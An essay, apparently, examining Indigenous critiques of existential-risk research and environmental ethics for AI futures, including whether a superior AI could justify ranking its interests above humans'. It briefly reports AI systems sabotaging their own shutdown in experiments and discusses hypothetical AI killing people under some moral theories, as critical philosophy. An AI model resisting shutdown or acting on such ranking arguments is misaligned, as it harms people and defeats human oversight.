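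It is also hard to show that a whole literature has a racial motive. An AI that killed everyone would kill every Indigenous person too, and a writer can want to prevent that for everyone's sake while imagining the future too narrowly. According to *Apocalypse from Below*, critics of apocalyptic politics also worry that fear of the end produces authoritarian and discriminatory policies. Other political theorists defend the idea of apocalypse and want to reclaim it.

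### Obligations between relatives

Much of this criticism draws on an ethics in which people have obligations to animals, plants and places as well as to each other. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) sets out Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota versions of it. The paper starts from the belief that "man is neither height nor centre of creation", and that humans have relatives among animals, plants, winds, rocks and mountains. It quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote that respect for other forms of life requires people to discipline themselves and to seek agreements with those beings on terms both accept.

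The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista illustrates this with the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child of the sky father and his daughter. His family buried him, and the first taro plant grew from his body. Taro became the Hawaiians' main food. A second child, named after him, was an ancestor of the people. Taro is therefore an elder brother who feeds the family, and the family must look after him in return. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a food made from taro, is on the table.

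An ecocentrist also values land for its own sake, but kinship gives people duties to particular beings and places, much as they owe their own grandmother things they do not owe every old woman. On this view, the hide hunters wronged the bison as well as the Lakota, and paying for the lost meat would not have repaired the relationship between them. But Ostler (1999), in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan*, finds that Lakota and Nakota people held several views of the bison's decline, which changed over time and sometimes agreed with Western explanations.

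### Should machines be relatives too?

Lewis and colleagues wrote their essay in reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, because they thought he still put human flourishing at the centre. They propose including AI among humanity's relatives instead of treating it as a tool or a slave.

Arista suggests thinking of AI as ʻĀIna, a play on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land. Developers now use AI to increase their own wealth and power, which she considers a one-sided relationship that harms people and the Earth. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, draws on her grandfather's teaching that stones are ancestors who can speak and want to help. Computers contain minerals from the ground, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. Kite doesn't ask whether a machine is intelligent enough to deserve respect, because in Lakota thought spirits come from elsewhere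 and humans cannot create them.

In early 2018, the Cree artist Archer Pechawis raised the idea of accepting AI as kin at a dinner party with mostly Native friends from several nations. Most of them opposed it, some vehemently, and one guest later wrote that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, immediately worked out the kinship terms, such as *nisîmis* for an AI that was a younger brother or sister. He would accept an AI as a relative, with the proviso that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. That suggests closeness to humans still matters to him, whereas Kite thinks such tests are irrelevant. All four writers say that they do not speak for their communities.

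Views of the future also differ. Mitchell and Chaudhury welcome Indigenous futurism, but the reading list of the Tishman Center's *Is The World Ending?* includes a 2020 text by the group Indigenous Action, subtitled *An Indigenous Anti-Futurist Manifesto*.

Pechawis fears AI systems that work for governments and corporations and follow the values that led to genocide and environmental collapse. Such systems would repeat their makers' mistakes "with greater consequences" and less public accountability. He does not worry about a rogue superintelligence destroying humanity, but AI systems have since sabotaged their own shutdown in experiments, so that risk is harder to dismiss than it was in 2018. His fear of obedient AI has held up better because it does not depend on the technology malfunctioning.

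He would like Indigenous people to build AI on their own values. But he expects their share of AI to be tiny, because they make up only about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of the United States'. He also suggests teaching Indigenous languages and customs to any self-aware AI that is curious about people.

Kinship might make people more careful about how they build and use machines, but it only works if both sides are willing. The Anishinaabe routinely made strangers their relatives, but by Whyte's account the settlers felt no need to take part. An AI with that much power might also feel no need to take part.

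### Precedent and scale

The objection holds against most claims that an AI catastrophe would be new. A more powerful group with different aims has often broken its agreements, taken land and destroyed the animals that the weaker group lived on. The history of the Plains is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than the gorilla's, because the two sides could talk, trade and sign treaties. That history also weakens the hope that communication would protect humans. But the Plains nations had some allies on the stronger side, while humans facing a misaligned AI might have none. In 1874, for example, Congress passed a bill to protect bison, though President Grant did not sign it, so it never became law.

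Anyone who accepts this history has more reason to take AI risk seriously, since it shows that the destruction of whole societies is not just science fiction. Studying it need not compete with research on extinction. Schuster and Woods searched the Scopus database in March 2020 and found 7,166 papers on genocide but only 100 on human extinction. They conclude that researchers on existential risk ignore a large and relevant literature, which is fair. The same figures support Bostrom's complaint that few people study extinction.

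The history also bears on who should decide how to prevent a catastrophe. In the Good Robot interview, one of the two describes a lecture on making volcanoes erupt to cool the planet. The speaker did not mention asking the people who live near the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of existential risk, urges researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic.

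But none of these precedents was global. Larry Gross, whom Whyte quotes, writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse". Survivors can keep a language alive, go to court and bring back bison. Schuster and Woods argue in a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, that care and cooperation have helped make recent catastrophes survivable. Care and cooperation could also help prevent human extinction, but they couldn't help people recover from it, because there would be no survivors.

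Critics can answer that some nations had no survivors either. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk people of Newfoundland, died in 1829, though some Mi'kmaq families say they have Beothuk ancestors. A nation that dies out completely has suffered a total catastrophe, and the survival of other peoples is little comfort, especially if those peoples caused it.

The size of such a loss depends on whether we count individuals or peoples. Suppose one disaster kills ten million people evenly across the world, and another kills all 10,000 members of a small nation. The first is a thousand times worse by number of deaths, but only the second ends a people. Human extinction would be the greatest possible loss by either measure, because it would kill everyone and end every surviving nation. The objection therefore shows that Bostrom badly understated the losses from smaller catastrophes,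 but not that any past catastrophe was as large as extinction would be. It also gives no way to weigh the end of one people against the end of all of them.

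## What follows for human-centred and wider ethics?

People who disagree about which beings count will also disagree about which AI futures to fear. For example, they may rank three possible outcomes differently. In outcome A, an AI kills every human, but forests, oceans and wild animals survive. In B, it destroys both humanity and the rest of nature. In C, humans keep control of AI and flourish, but farm more animals and convert more wild land. Estimates of the likelihood of A and B vary widely. C could result from AI that works as intended and makes meat and farmland cheaper.

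### Six views of three outcomes

Strong anthropocentrists value nature only for its use to people. Bryan Norton, an American environmental philosopher, defends a weaker anthropocentrism. In *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* (2008), he wants policy to reflect the full range of human values, not just economic ones. People also value nature as a teacher, as a source of solitude or religious experience, and as something to love.

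Peter Singer's sentientism gives equal weight to equal interests, regardless of species, and allows trade-offs between individuals. Tom Regan's rights view rejects such trade-offs because it holds that every "subject of a life", an individual with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has a right not to be treated as a mere means. In 1983 he was most confident that adult mammals met this definition.

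In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor extended respect to every living thing and denied that humans have more inherent worth than the rest. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester Aldo Leopold judged actions by their effect on the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the whole community of living things and land. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this "land ethic" into one of the best-known ecocentric theories.

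Most of these writers never discussed such outcomes, so the verdicts below apply their principles to a new case.

| View | A: humans die, nature survives | B: humans and nature both die | C: humans flourish, farming and land conversion grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anthropocentrism | Catastrophe: everyone who matters is dead | No worse than A: nature has no value without people to use it | Good, unless the damage rebounds on people |
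| Norton's weak anthropocentrism | Catastrophe: no one is left to love or value anything | Perhaps slightly worse than A: many people want wild nature to outlast them | Mixed: people prosper, but later generations lose wild places they might have loved |
| Singer's sentientism | Very bad: billions of deaths and no future people, though farming ends | Worse than A if wild animals' lives are good, better if they are mostly suffering | Depends on whether human happiness outweighs animal suffering |
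| Regan's rights view | A grave wrong to each person, if a moral agent is responsible | The same wrong, and a wrong to many animals too | Wrong, however much people benefit |
| Taylor's biocentrism | Bad for humans, whose worth equals that of other beings, but good for most other life | Worst: every living thing loses its own good | Wrong where minor human benefits cost other beings their lives |
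| Leopold and Callicott's ecocentrism | The land recovers, but Callicott would still condemn the killing | Worst: the whole community of life ends | Wrong, mainly because people destroy habitats |

Regan thinks that only moral agents can violate rights. A wolf does not violate a sheep's rights, and an AI with no grasp of right and wrong would not violate ours, though the people who recklessly released it would.

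In 1980 Callicott called domestic animals "living artifacts" and gave their suffering little weight in environmental ethics. He would object to outcome C much more because farmers clear forests to grow feed than because hens live in cages. Taylor distinguishes basic interests, such as staying alive, from those that people could give up without serious harm. He would let people kill plants to eat, but not clear a rainforest to make steak cheaper.

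For a sentientist, the choice between outcomes A and C depends partly on how many animals suffer for each person who benefits. People slaughter about 72 billion chickens a year. If each lives for six weeks, about 8.3 billion are alive at any time, roughly one per person. The chickens' misery would cancel out human happiness only if an hour of a chicken's life were as bad as an hour of a person's life is good. People also kill around a hundred billion farmed fish a year. If each fish lives for a year, there are about 12 per person, and each would need to suffer only a twelfth as much to cancel out the same happiness. If production doubled, each animal would need to suffer only half as much. A sentientist who is confident that fish suffer might therefore think outcome C is worse than a world without people, while one who doubts it might disagree.

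### Do the views converge in practice?

Norton thinks such disagreements matter less than philosophers suppose. In *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), he defends the convergence hypothesis, which predicts that a person who considers all human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable and consistent defender of nature's own value could also accept. If one neighbour wants a clean river for her grandchildren and another values the river for its own sake, both will oppose a chemical plant that would pollute it.

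Norton also has a historical reason for judging people by their actions. In the 1980s, some deep ecologists, who hold that nature has value of its own, judged other environmentalists by their motives. He complains that they grouped Gifford Pinchot, who secured 172 million acres of national forest for the public, with robber barons.

Outcome B supports the convergence hypothesis because all six views give people reason to prevent it, apart from a complication about wild animals. The agreement also covers more of AI policy than it first seems, because nobody knows how to build an AI that would kill every human but reliably spare the forests. An ecocentrist who preferred A to B would still have a strong reason to oppose releasing any AI that might cause either.

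However, they could disagree about which danger deserves more money. Suppose one safety measure would cut the chance of outcome A by three percentage points, and another would cut the chance of outcome B by two. A strong anthropocentrist, who thinks the two outcomes equally bad, should choose the measure against A. An ecocentrist who thinks A is half as bad as B should choose the measure against B, because half of three is less than two.

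The disagreement over outcome C is more practical, since people can already choose how much land to convert and how to treat farm animals. Norton's reasons would protect many wild places but would do much less for farmed chickens. People could keep wolves in large reserves for future generations to admire and still build more broiler sheds elsewhere. A weak anthropocentrist can object that cruelty conflicts with people's considered values. That objection would fail if people decided, after careful thought, that cheap chicken was worth the suffering, but Regan's would still apply.

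Other critics doubt that the views converge even on wild nature. *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995) argues that Norton's method of making policy cannot produce the agreement he promises. Norton responds that his critic misreads deep ecologists as saying that no species may ever go extinct. Few people would refuse to eradicate a deadly parasite, but Norton promises agreement only with "consistent and reasonable" opponents. If he called everyone who still disagreed unreasonable, no evidence could count against his hypothesis.

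*Convergence in environmental values* (2000) defends Norton with empirical evidence and faults his critics for relying on theory alone. Such evidence can show that people with different values support similar policies today, when everyone needs soil, clean water and insects that pollinate crops. If AI helped people make food and oxygen without most wild species, this shared interest would weaken, and their different values would matter more.

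The philosopher Katie McShane accepts convergence for the sake of argument but thinks motives still matter. In her view, people cannot love something if they believe its value depends entirely on serving their interests. Norton replies that he loves wild wolves and his dog Max without believing their value is independent of humans. He compares his opponents to people who insist that every heroic act is secretly selfish.

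Norton may well be right about his own feelings, but motives matter more when people are deciding what to build into a machine. An AI that protects forests for people's grandchildren and one that protects them for the forests' own sake could behave identically in every test, but the first would have no reason to continue if humanity died out.

### The problem of wild animal suffering

Some sentientists think outcome B might not be the worst, because many wild animals may have bad lives. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life. If the population is stable, on average only two of them will survive to breed. Most of the others starve or are eaten while young, so if tadpoles can feel, most frog lives may be bad.

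The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in his model, and the corrected version leaves the question open. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret still thinks it plausible that suffering predominates in most wild animals' lives.

If so, outcome A would leave this suffering in place and remove the only species that might one day learn to reduce it. Outcome B would end the suffering, but would do terrible harm to everyone killed. Even the land conversion in outcome C could do some good if it left fewer wild animals to suffer. A sentientist can accept these conclusions and still oppose bringing about B, because the evidence about wild animals' lives is poor, killing billions of people would be monstrous, and nobody could undo the result if the pessimists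 were wrong.

Most ecocentrists would strongly object to this way of judging nature. To them, a pond where herons eat most of the tadpoles is healthy. Under Taylor's rule of non-interference, people would leave it alone, and Regan also wants people to let wild animals be. So people who value animals and people who value ecosystems may disagree with each other more sharply than either group disagrees with Norton.

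### The last man

In outcome B, a strong anthropocentrist condemns the deaths of the people but does not object to what happens to the forests. The philosopher Richard Routley thought this was a serious mistake and devised a thought experiment in 1973 to expose it. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) examines how it works. In the thought experiment, one man has survived the collapse of the world system and sets about killing every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly.

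Routley aimed the example at a principle he found in a 1972 book on economics and the environment. The principle holds that people should be able to do as they wish, provided that they do not harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. It permits what the last man does, because he has no other humans to harm and does not injure himself. Routley thought the man's actions were obviously wrong. If he was right, the principle is false. Since Routley considered the principle central to Western ethics, he concluded that people needed a new, environmental ethic.

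Lamb points out that the example leaves the content of this new ethic almost entirely open. A person can condemn the last man without believing that trees have rights. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey thought that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that this duty would not be owed to the painting.

This ethic may not be new. In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human could ever live in or see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He still thought it better that the beautiful world should exist.

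But by 1912 Moore had changed his mind and thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. His change of view is a reason for caution about thought experiments like these. People who imagine a beautiful empty world are looking at it in their minds, and their pleasure in it may influence their judgement.

Routley also described a group of last people who kill every wild animal and fish, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They treat the land much as people do in outcome C, but no later generation suffers for it. Anyone who still thinks they act wrongly must believe that land conversion can be wrong for reasons other than its effects on future people, and a sentientist would consider the killing of the animals a sufficient reason.

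### What if the last man were an AI?

Suppose the last man dies without harming anything, and an AI then dismantles the living world for its materials. Even if the AI is not a moral agent and so cannot act wrongly, the result could still be bad. An anthropocentrist would have difficulty explaining why.

One human-centred way to condemn Routley's last man is to criticise his character. In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hill discussed a man who cut down the trees in his garden and covered it with asphalt, and asked what sort of person would do that. The last man likewise seems to lack humility or gratitude. This criticism makes little sense for an AI, because it is not a human being who has fallen short of human ideals. It is not a vandal either, since it has a use for the material.

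An anthropocentrist could appeal instead to the wishes of the dead. A woman might spend her life replanting a forest and hope that it will outlast her. If people can wrong a dead friend by breaking a promise to him, perhaps the destruction of the forest is bad for her even after her death. But on this view, whether destruction is bad depends on what people happened to want. If nobody had discovered a certain worm on the ocean floor, nobody would have hoped it would survive, so its destruction would not matter.

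Norton faces a similar difficulty. He writes that his work for wolves is meant to benefit future generations of humans who, he hopes, will love them. If humans went extinct, there would be no such generations. Someone who loves wolves might naturally want them to survive even if nobody is left to see them, but if Norton said this, it would be hard to tell his position from the view that wolves matter for their own sake.

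Routley considered extending the freedom principle to forbid actions that would harm other people if those people were placed in the environment. The extended principle would count against dismantling the Earth, because anyone placed on what remained would die. He admitted that the suggestion was "none too adequate". It explains why a real event is bad by appealing to the harm it would do to people who will never be there.

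Another response is that nothing can be good or bad once humans are gone, because there is no value without people to do the valuing. Richard and Val Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), set out the reasoning behind this idea:

1. Values depend on what valuers prefer.
2. What valuers prefer depends on their interests.
3. Valuers are humans.
4. Therefore, values depend on human interests.

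They accept that the conclusion follows, but not that all the premises are true. The second premise is doubtful because people often prefer things that do not benefit them, as when someone leaves money to protect a forest she will never visit.

An AI makes the third premise doubtful too. If it has preferences, it may be a valuer, and after human extinction it would be the most powerful one left. Anyone who believes that values depend on what existing valuers prefer may then have to accept that replacing forests with computers is an improvement. An anthropocentrist can avoid this by insisting that only human preferences count. But Routley and Routley object that defining "value" this way doesn't justify the restriction, just as a club's rules don't justify excluding people. The anthropocentrist could also judge the future by what people value now, but then the worm on the ocean floor is again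 no loss.

A sentientist can condemn what the AI does for as long as it harms animals that feel. If the AI waited until the last animal had died naturally and then cleared away the plants, a sentientist would have no more grounds to object than a strong anthropocentrist. A biocentrist or an ecocentrist could still say directly that a further loss had occurred. Whether this is an advantage depends on how confident one is that the loss is real. Someone who feels no regret at the thought of a planet with no plants and no one to miss them can consistently deny that it is.

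### Must wider ethics welcome human extinction?

If nature matters for its own sake and humans are destroying it, outcome A may seem good. Some pro-extinctionists want humans to die out for the sake of other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to stop having children. Like nearly all pro-extinctionists, it opposes killing anyone, though the Gaia Liberation Front has called for killing all humans.

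In a 2018 essay for The New York Times, the philosopher Todd May argued that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also make the world better. Humans cause animals enormous suffering by changing the climate, taking their habitats and factory farming them. Humans also create things that no other species does, such as science and literature, and losing these would be tragic. But most people would not sacrifice human lives to save the works of Shakespeare. May argued that unless animals count for very little, it is hard to see how such achievements could justify the amount of suffering humans inflict on them.

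May did not want anyone to die. He argued that ending existing lives would cause great suffering and deprive people of the futures they hope for, whereas people who never exist lose nothing in this way. His argument could support having no more children, but it does not support an AI killing people.

The argument also depends on humans continuing to harm animals and nature. If people gave up factory farming and restored wild land, they could keep achievements like Shakespeare's while doing much less harm to animals. A sentientist should also count the happiness of future people, as well as their art and science. And if most of the world's suffering occurs in the wild, most of it would continue after human extinction.

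Regan was more worried that ecocentrists might approve of killing. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, he called an ethic like Leopold's "environmental fascism", because it seemed to allow sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. Many ecologists support shooting deer when a forest has too many. Humans do far more damage than deer, so an ethic that considered only the health of the land would seem to recommend shooting people as well.

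Some defenders of wider ethics had invited this suspicion. Callicott wrote in 1980 that the amount of misanthropy in modern environmentalism was a measure of how biocentric it had become. Taylor suggested in 1981 that if the rest of the community of life could speak, it would probably greet the end of humanity with "Good riddance". But Taylor was not recommending murder, because he also believed that each human has the same inherent worth as any other living thing.

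Callicott later replied to Regan that the land ethic adds to people's older duties rather than replacing them. A person belongs to a family, a country and humanity as well as to the community of life. Callicott proposed two rules for conflicts between these duties. Duties to closer and older communities usually come first, but duties based on stronger interests can override them. In a dispute over logging, the first rule favours the loggers, but the second can favour the forest because the loggers could find other work, while nobody could replace trees that took a thousand years to grow.

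Neither rule would allow a person to bring about outcome A. Humanity is a closer community than the biosphere, and no interest is stronger than people's interest in staying alive. Even if killing people saved thousands of species, survival would be at stake on both sides, so the duty to the closer community would take priority.

This is a good answer to Regan as long as the agent is human. But which community is closest depends on the agent. An AI has no human family and may not belong to humanity, so under Callicott's rules it might have no reason to put people first. A land ethic that is safe for a person to hold could therefore be dangerous if an AI held it. Regan's rights do not have this weakness, because every moral agent has to respect them.

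### Whose interests should AI serve?

Andrea Owe and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute propose that people who work on AI ethics consider nonhumans more often and more consistently. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, and 38 of 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. The main exception to this neglect was research on whether AI systems themselves have moral status.

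Everyone in the table except a strong anthropocentrist could support this proposal, because Owe and Baum do not say which nonhumans to consider or how to weigh them against people. This omission is also the proposal's main difficulty, since a developer who accepted it would still not know whether to protect individual deer or the forest the deer were damaging. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) later surveyed theories of which natural and artificial things have value for their own sake. It can help a developer understand the options, but someone still has to choose between them before a machine can act.

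Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had much longer to think. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition. In its standard form, the AI would consult only the wishes of humans alive at the time. Moret would include the wishes of every sentient being, present and future, along with those of any digital minds that could feel.

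Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell have suggested that animals might be safe even if an AI consulted only humans, because people already care about animals to some extent and might care more after reflection. Moret compares this to an AI that consulted only men, or only the head of the company that built it. Those consulted might decide on reflection to treat everyone else well, but no one else would want to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on people, given how people treat them now.

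The AI would model each animal's mind and work out what the animal would want if it had greater knowledge and understanding. Moret admits that nobody knows what such an idealised squirrel would prefer. Predators might want to go on killing, but Moret expects that their prey's much stronger desire not to suffer would outweigh this.

The AI would count future beings only once they existed. If it could count beings it expected to create, it might create huge numbers of digital minds that were very easy to please, and then ignore everybody else.

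Even without digital minds, humans would be heavily outnumbered if every sentient animal counted equally. With a billion billion such animals alive, humans would have about one vote in 125 million. Giving simpler minds less weight would reduce the imbalance, but the designers would have to decide how much less. An AI that served all these animals might also rebuild nature to end predation and starvation, which would horrify most ecocentrists.

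Moret's most serious concern is that a near miss could be worse than a more modest failure. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them but fail to recognise their suffering. A simple error could even make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted. Trying to include animals could also provoke a backlash from people who want AI to serve only humans. Moret therefore concludes that there are strong reasons for the proposal, but that it is unclear whether anyone should try it in practice.

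In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) thinks even sentientism is too narrow and proposes AI that avoids harming the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth as one interdependent system. The main argument starts from human interests: AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms them because they depend on the rest of life as an organ depends on the body.

This argument resembles Norton's convergence hypothesis and shares its weakness. It works well for damage on the scale of outcome B, but less well for a rare beetle whose extinction would make no noticeable difference to anyone. It would also weaken if technology made people less dependent on other species, as outcome C might require.

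Korecki also considers giving the biosphere moral rights, so that protecting it would not depend on human interests. But an AI that respected those rights might kill people to stop them destroying nature. Korecki replies that humans are part of the biosphere, so harming them would harm it. The reply is weak because Korecki does not count every death as harm to the biosphere. Korecki defines harm as breaking the biosphere's cycles, destroying its systems beyond their ability to recover, or reducing the number of living beings they can support. By that standard, human extinction might do the biosphere more good than harm.

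Another idea is to make the machine depend on nature. Its body would need certain natural cycles to keep working and would decompose at the end of its life, so it would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. But people depend on nature too, and this has not stopped them from destroying the parts they could do without.

Another obstacle, which Korecki accepts, is that nobody understands the biosphere well enough to predict the effects of managing it. He warns that helping one species could damage others. He would therefore use AI first to study nature, for example by trying to interpret animal communication, and perhaps to speak for ecosystems in court.

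A less ambitious design could borrow from several of these views. It could forbid an AI to kill people whatever the benefit to other species, as Regan would, and require it to prevent harm to animals when this requires no significant sacrifice, as Singer, Ziesche and others have proposed. Such an AI would not need to know what a squirrel would want on reflection or what is best for the whole biosphere. It would not prevent outcome C either, because many people would regard more expensive meat as a significant sacrifice. They would still be free to change their minds about that.

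## If humans may rank above animals, may AI rank above humans?

A rule that forbids an AI to kill people, however much other species would gain, needs a justification. Many people would say that human interests count for more because human minds can do far more than those of other animals, which is also how they justify eating chickens. By the same reasoning, a machine's interests would count for more than a human's if its mental capacities were greater, as they might be one day.

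The argument has five steps:

1. The greater a being's mental capacities, the more its interests count.
2. Humans have much greater mental capacities than chickens.
3. So human interests count for more than chickens' interests, and humans may put their own first.
4. An AI could exceed humans in mental capacities by as much as humans exceed chickens.
5. So the AI's interests would count for more than human interests, and it could put its own first.

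An example with invented numbers shows how closely the two conclusions are linked. Suppose each unit of benefit or harm counts 0.01 if it happens to a chicken, 1 if it happens to a human and 100 if it happens to an AI. Suppose also that a chicken and a human each lose 1,000 units of benefit when they die.

| Choice | Weighted loss to the victim | Weighted gain to the killer | Does the formula allow it? |
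|---|---|---|---|
| A human gains 1 unit by killing a chicken | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| A human gains 20 units by killing a chicken | 10 | 20 × 1 = 20 | Yes |
| An AI gains 1 unit by killing a human | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1 × 100 = 100 | No |
| An AI gains 20 units by killing a human | 1,000 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | Yes |

The formula rules out some killing. If a chicken dinner is only one unit better than a bean stew, a person who accepts the formula should eat the stew. But the formula sets the same threshold, 10 units, for a human killing a chicken and an AI killing a human. Any benefit large enough to justify the first would therefore justify the second if the AI received it.

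This argument is about what an AI could justify rather than what it would do. An AI could kill people for their resources without any theory of whose interests count. The argument still matters to anyone choosing an AI's values, because a system that learned the first premise from people might apply it more broadly than they intended.

### Beings above persons

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick considered a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal if others gain more than it loses, but we may never sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. Nozick then asked whether beings from another galaxy, who stood to us as we stand to animals, could treat us the way we treat animals.

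He distinguished three kinds of moral status. Nobody may sacrifice a being of the highest status for anyone else's sake. Others may sacrifice a being of middle status, but only for beings above it. Others may sacrifice a being of the lowest status for its equals too. People usually assume they have the highest status. But if they had middle status and never met a being above them, they would not notice the difference, because the rule against sacrificing people would apply in every situation they faced.

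Nozick imagined aliens who go through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and then fourteen more. The aliens claim that they can see from the final stage that sacrificing humans for their benefit is right, and that humans are too primitive to understand why. Nozick pointed out that a later stage need not be better, since senility also comes only after the earlier stages of life. He left open whether the aliens were right.

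A superintelligence could likewise claim to outrank humans. Its skill at physics or persuasion would be some evidence that it reasoned well, but not that it had good values. The claim would also be very convenient for the AI, just as it is convenient for humans to believe that they outrank pigs.

### A line that all persons have crossed

Allen Buchanan, another American philosopher, thinks no being would rank above persons. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he considers whether people with greatly enhanced minds would have a higher moral status than everyone else. He argues that persons are beings who can understand reasons and act on them, and that everyone who can do this has the same status, no matter how well they do it. John Rawls had earlier compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even if some are closer to the centre.

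Most people already believe that a brilliant surgeon has no stronger right to life than her patient. If the same is true of an AI, its greater intelligence gives it no more right to kill us. The Irish Times' *Meet the philosopher who thinks AI ought to have the same moral* (2025) reports that Will Ratoff, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, accepts that sufficiently advanced artificial people would be our moral equals. The article presents even this as nightmarish, because people might find it easier to kill humans if they thought humans were worth no more than an online application. But Ratoff's conclusion raises the moral status of some machines without lowering anyone else's.

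It is hard to explain why the line falls where it does. Jeff McMahan, in "Challenges to Human Equality" (2008), points out that the capacities that supposedly put humans above animals come in degrees. If more reasoning ability makes a huge moral difference up to a certain level, it is strange that any further amount should make none. A line high enough to exclude pigs and chimpanzees would also exclude newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. A defender could include them because they are human, but would then be relying on species rather than capacities.

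Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, call it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above the one threshold that matters and that no engineered being could reach a higher one. If chimpanzees could do philosophy, they might place the threshold just below themselves.

Thomas Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan has not ruled out a moral status higher than that of persons. Being able to feel gives a dog a status that a stone lacks, and being able to act on reasons is supposed to give a person a higher one. Some further ability might do the same, and humans may be as unable to imagine it as a dog is to imagine a promise. Douglas adds that even if higher beings made it easier to justify harming ordinary people, it would be harder to justify harming the higher beings themselves. The overall distribution of protection might therefore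 be no worse, though this is unlikely to reassure the people whom higher beings could sacrifice.

Equal status would not guarantee equal freedom either. Children have the same moral status as adults, but adults decide where children live and what they may buy. A superintelligence could regard humans as equals in Buchanan's sense and still think them too incompetent to run their own affairs.

Other arguments for ranking nothing above humans face a similar problem. People might say that humans come first because they create art, love deeply or can be very happy, but an AI or a genetically engineered being might do more of all these things. Even a threshold above which all beings count equally could have alarming results if a powerful AI tried to get as many beings as possible above it. The most efficient plan might be to fill the Earth with minds that barely qualified, since each would count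 as much as a human and use less energy.

### Taking humanity's side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for a special trait. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, he argues that "it's a human being" is a good reason for a person to help someone, and that humans can be important to each other without being important to the universe.

Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens take control of the Earth. They know a great deal about humans, and they conclude that the world would be better without us. Some people might think they should help the aliens, because the aliens judged the matter impartially. Williams thinks the right response to these people is to ask, "Which side are you on?"

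If people favour humans because they are human themselves, they avoid the ranking argument, since it makes no difference how clever an AI is or how much it enjoys its life. But loyalty to a race can feel as natural as loyalty to a species, and Peter Singer objects that people have always asked which side someone is on in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to silence anyone who questions the cause.

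Loyalty justifies some actions better than others. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before he saves a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's daughter to get his own a kidney. Similarly, loyalty to humans might justify rescuing one person before a hundred dogs, but it does little to justify keeping billions of chickens in misery for cheaper meat. It is a much stronger reason to resist an AI that threatened to kill everyone. Humans wouldn't first have to prove that they matter more than the AI, just as a small country can defend itself against a larger one without proving that its citizens matter more.

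However, Williams gives the AI no reason to spare us. An AI could be loyal to other AIs and ask any machine that sympathised with humans which side it was on. Williams never claimed that the aliens would have to agree with him, so this does not refute him. But his appeal to loyalty is useful mainly before anyone builds a superintelligence, as a reason for people to be careful and to try to make it loyal to humans.

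### Equal interests, unequal numbers

Singer rejects the first premise. On his principle of equal consideration of interests, pain of the same intensity and length is equally bad whoever feels it. Intelligence matters only because it affects which interests a being has. For example, a person who learns she will die next month may spend it in dread, while a chicken will not. But if an AI and a human were in equal pain, the AI's pain would not count for more merely because the AI was better at mathematics.

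People who want AI to give human interests the same weight as its own have to give animals' interests the same weight as human ones. A human could then no longer justify killing a chicken to gain 20 units of welfare if the chicken would lose 1,000. A defender of eating meat could argue that chickens lose far less than that by dying, but could not give the loss less weight because it was a chicken's.

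Equal consideration does not make humans safe, because an AI population could have far more total welfare than humanity. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain that people could copy a digital mind quickly, run it much faster than a human brain and perhaps design it to feel much greater pleasure. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gains far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Such a being resembles Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to let it take everything.

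If there were a million digital minds with feelings like ours and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber today's 8 billion humans after 13 years. If each ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, 8 million of them would have as much experience in a year as all of humanity. If each also felt everything ten times as intensely, 800,000 would feel as much as humanity does.

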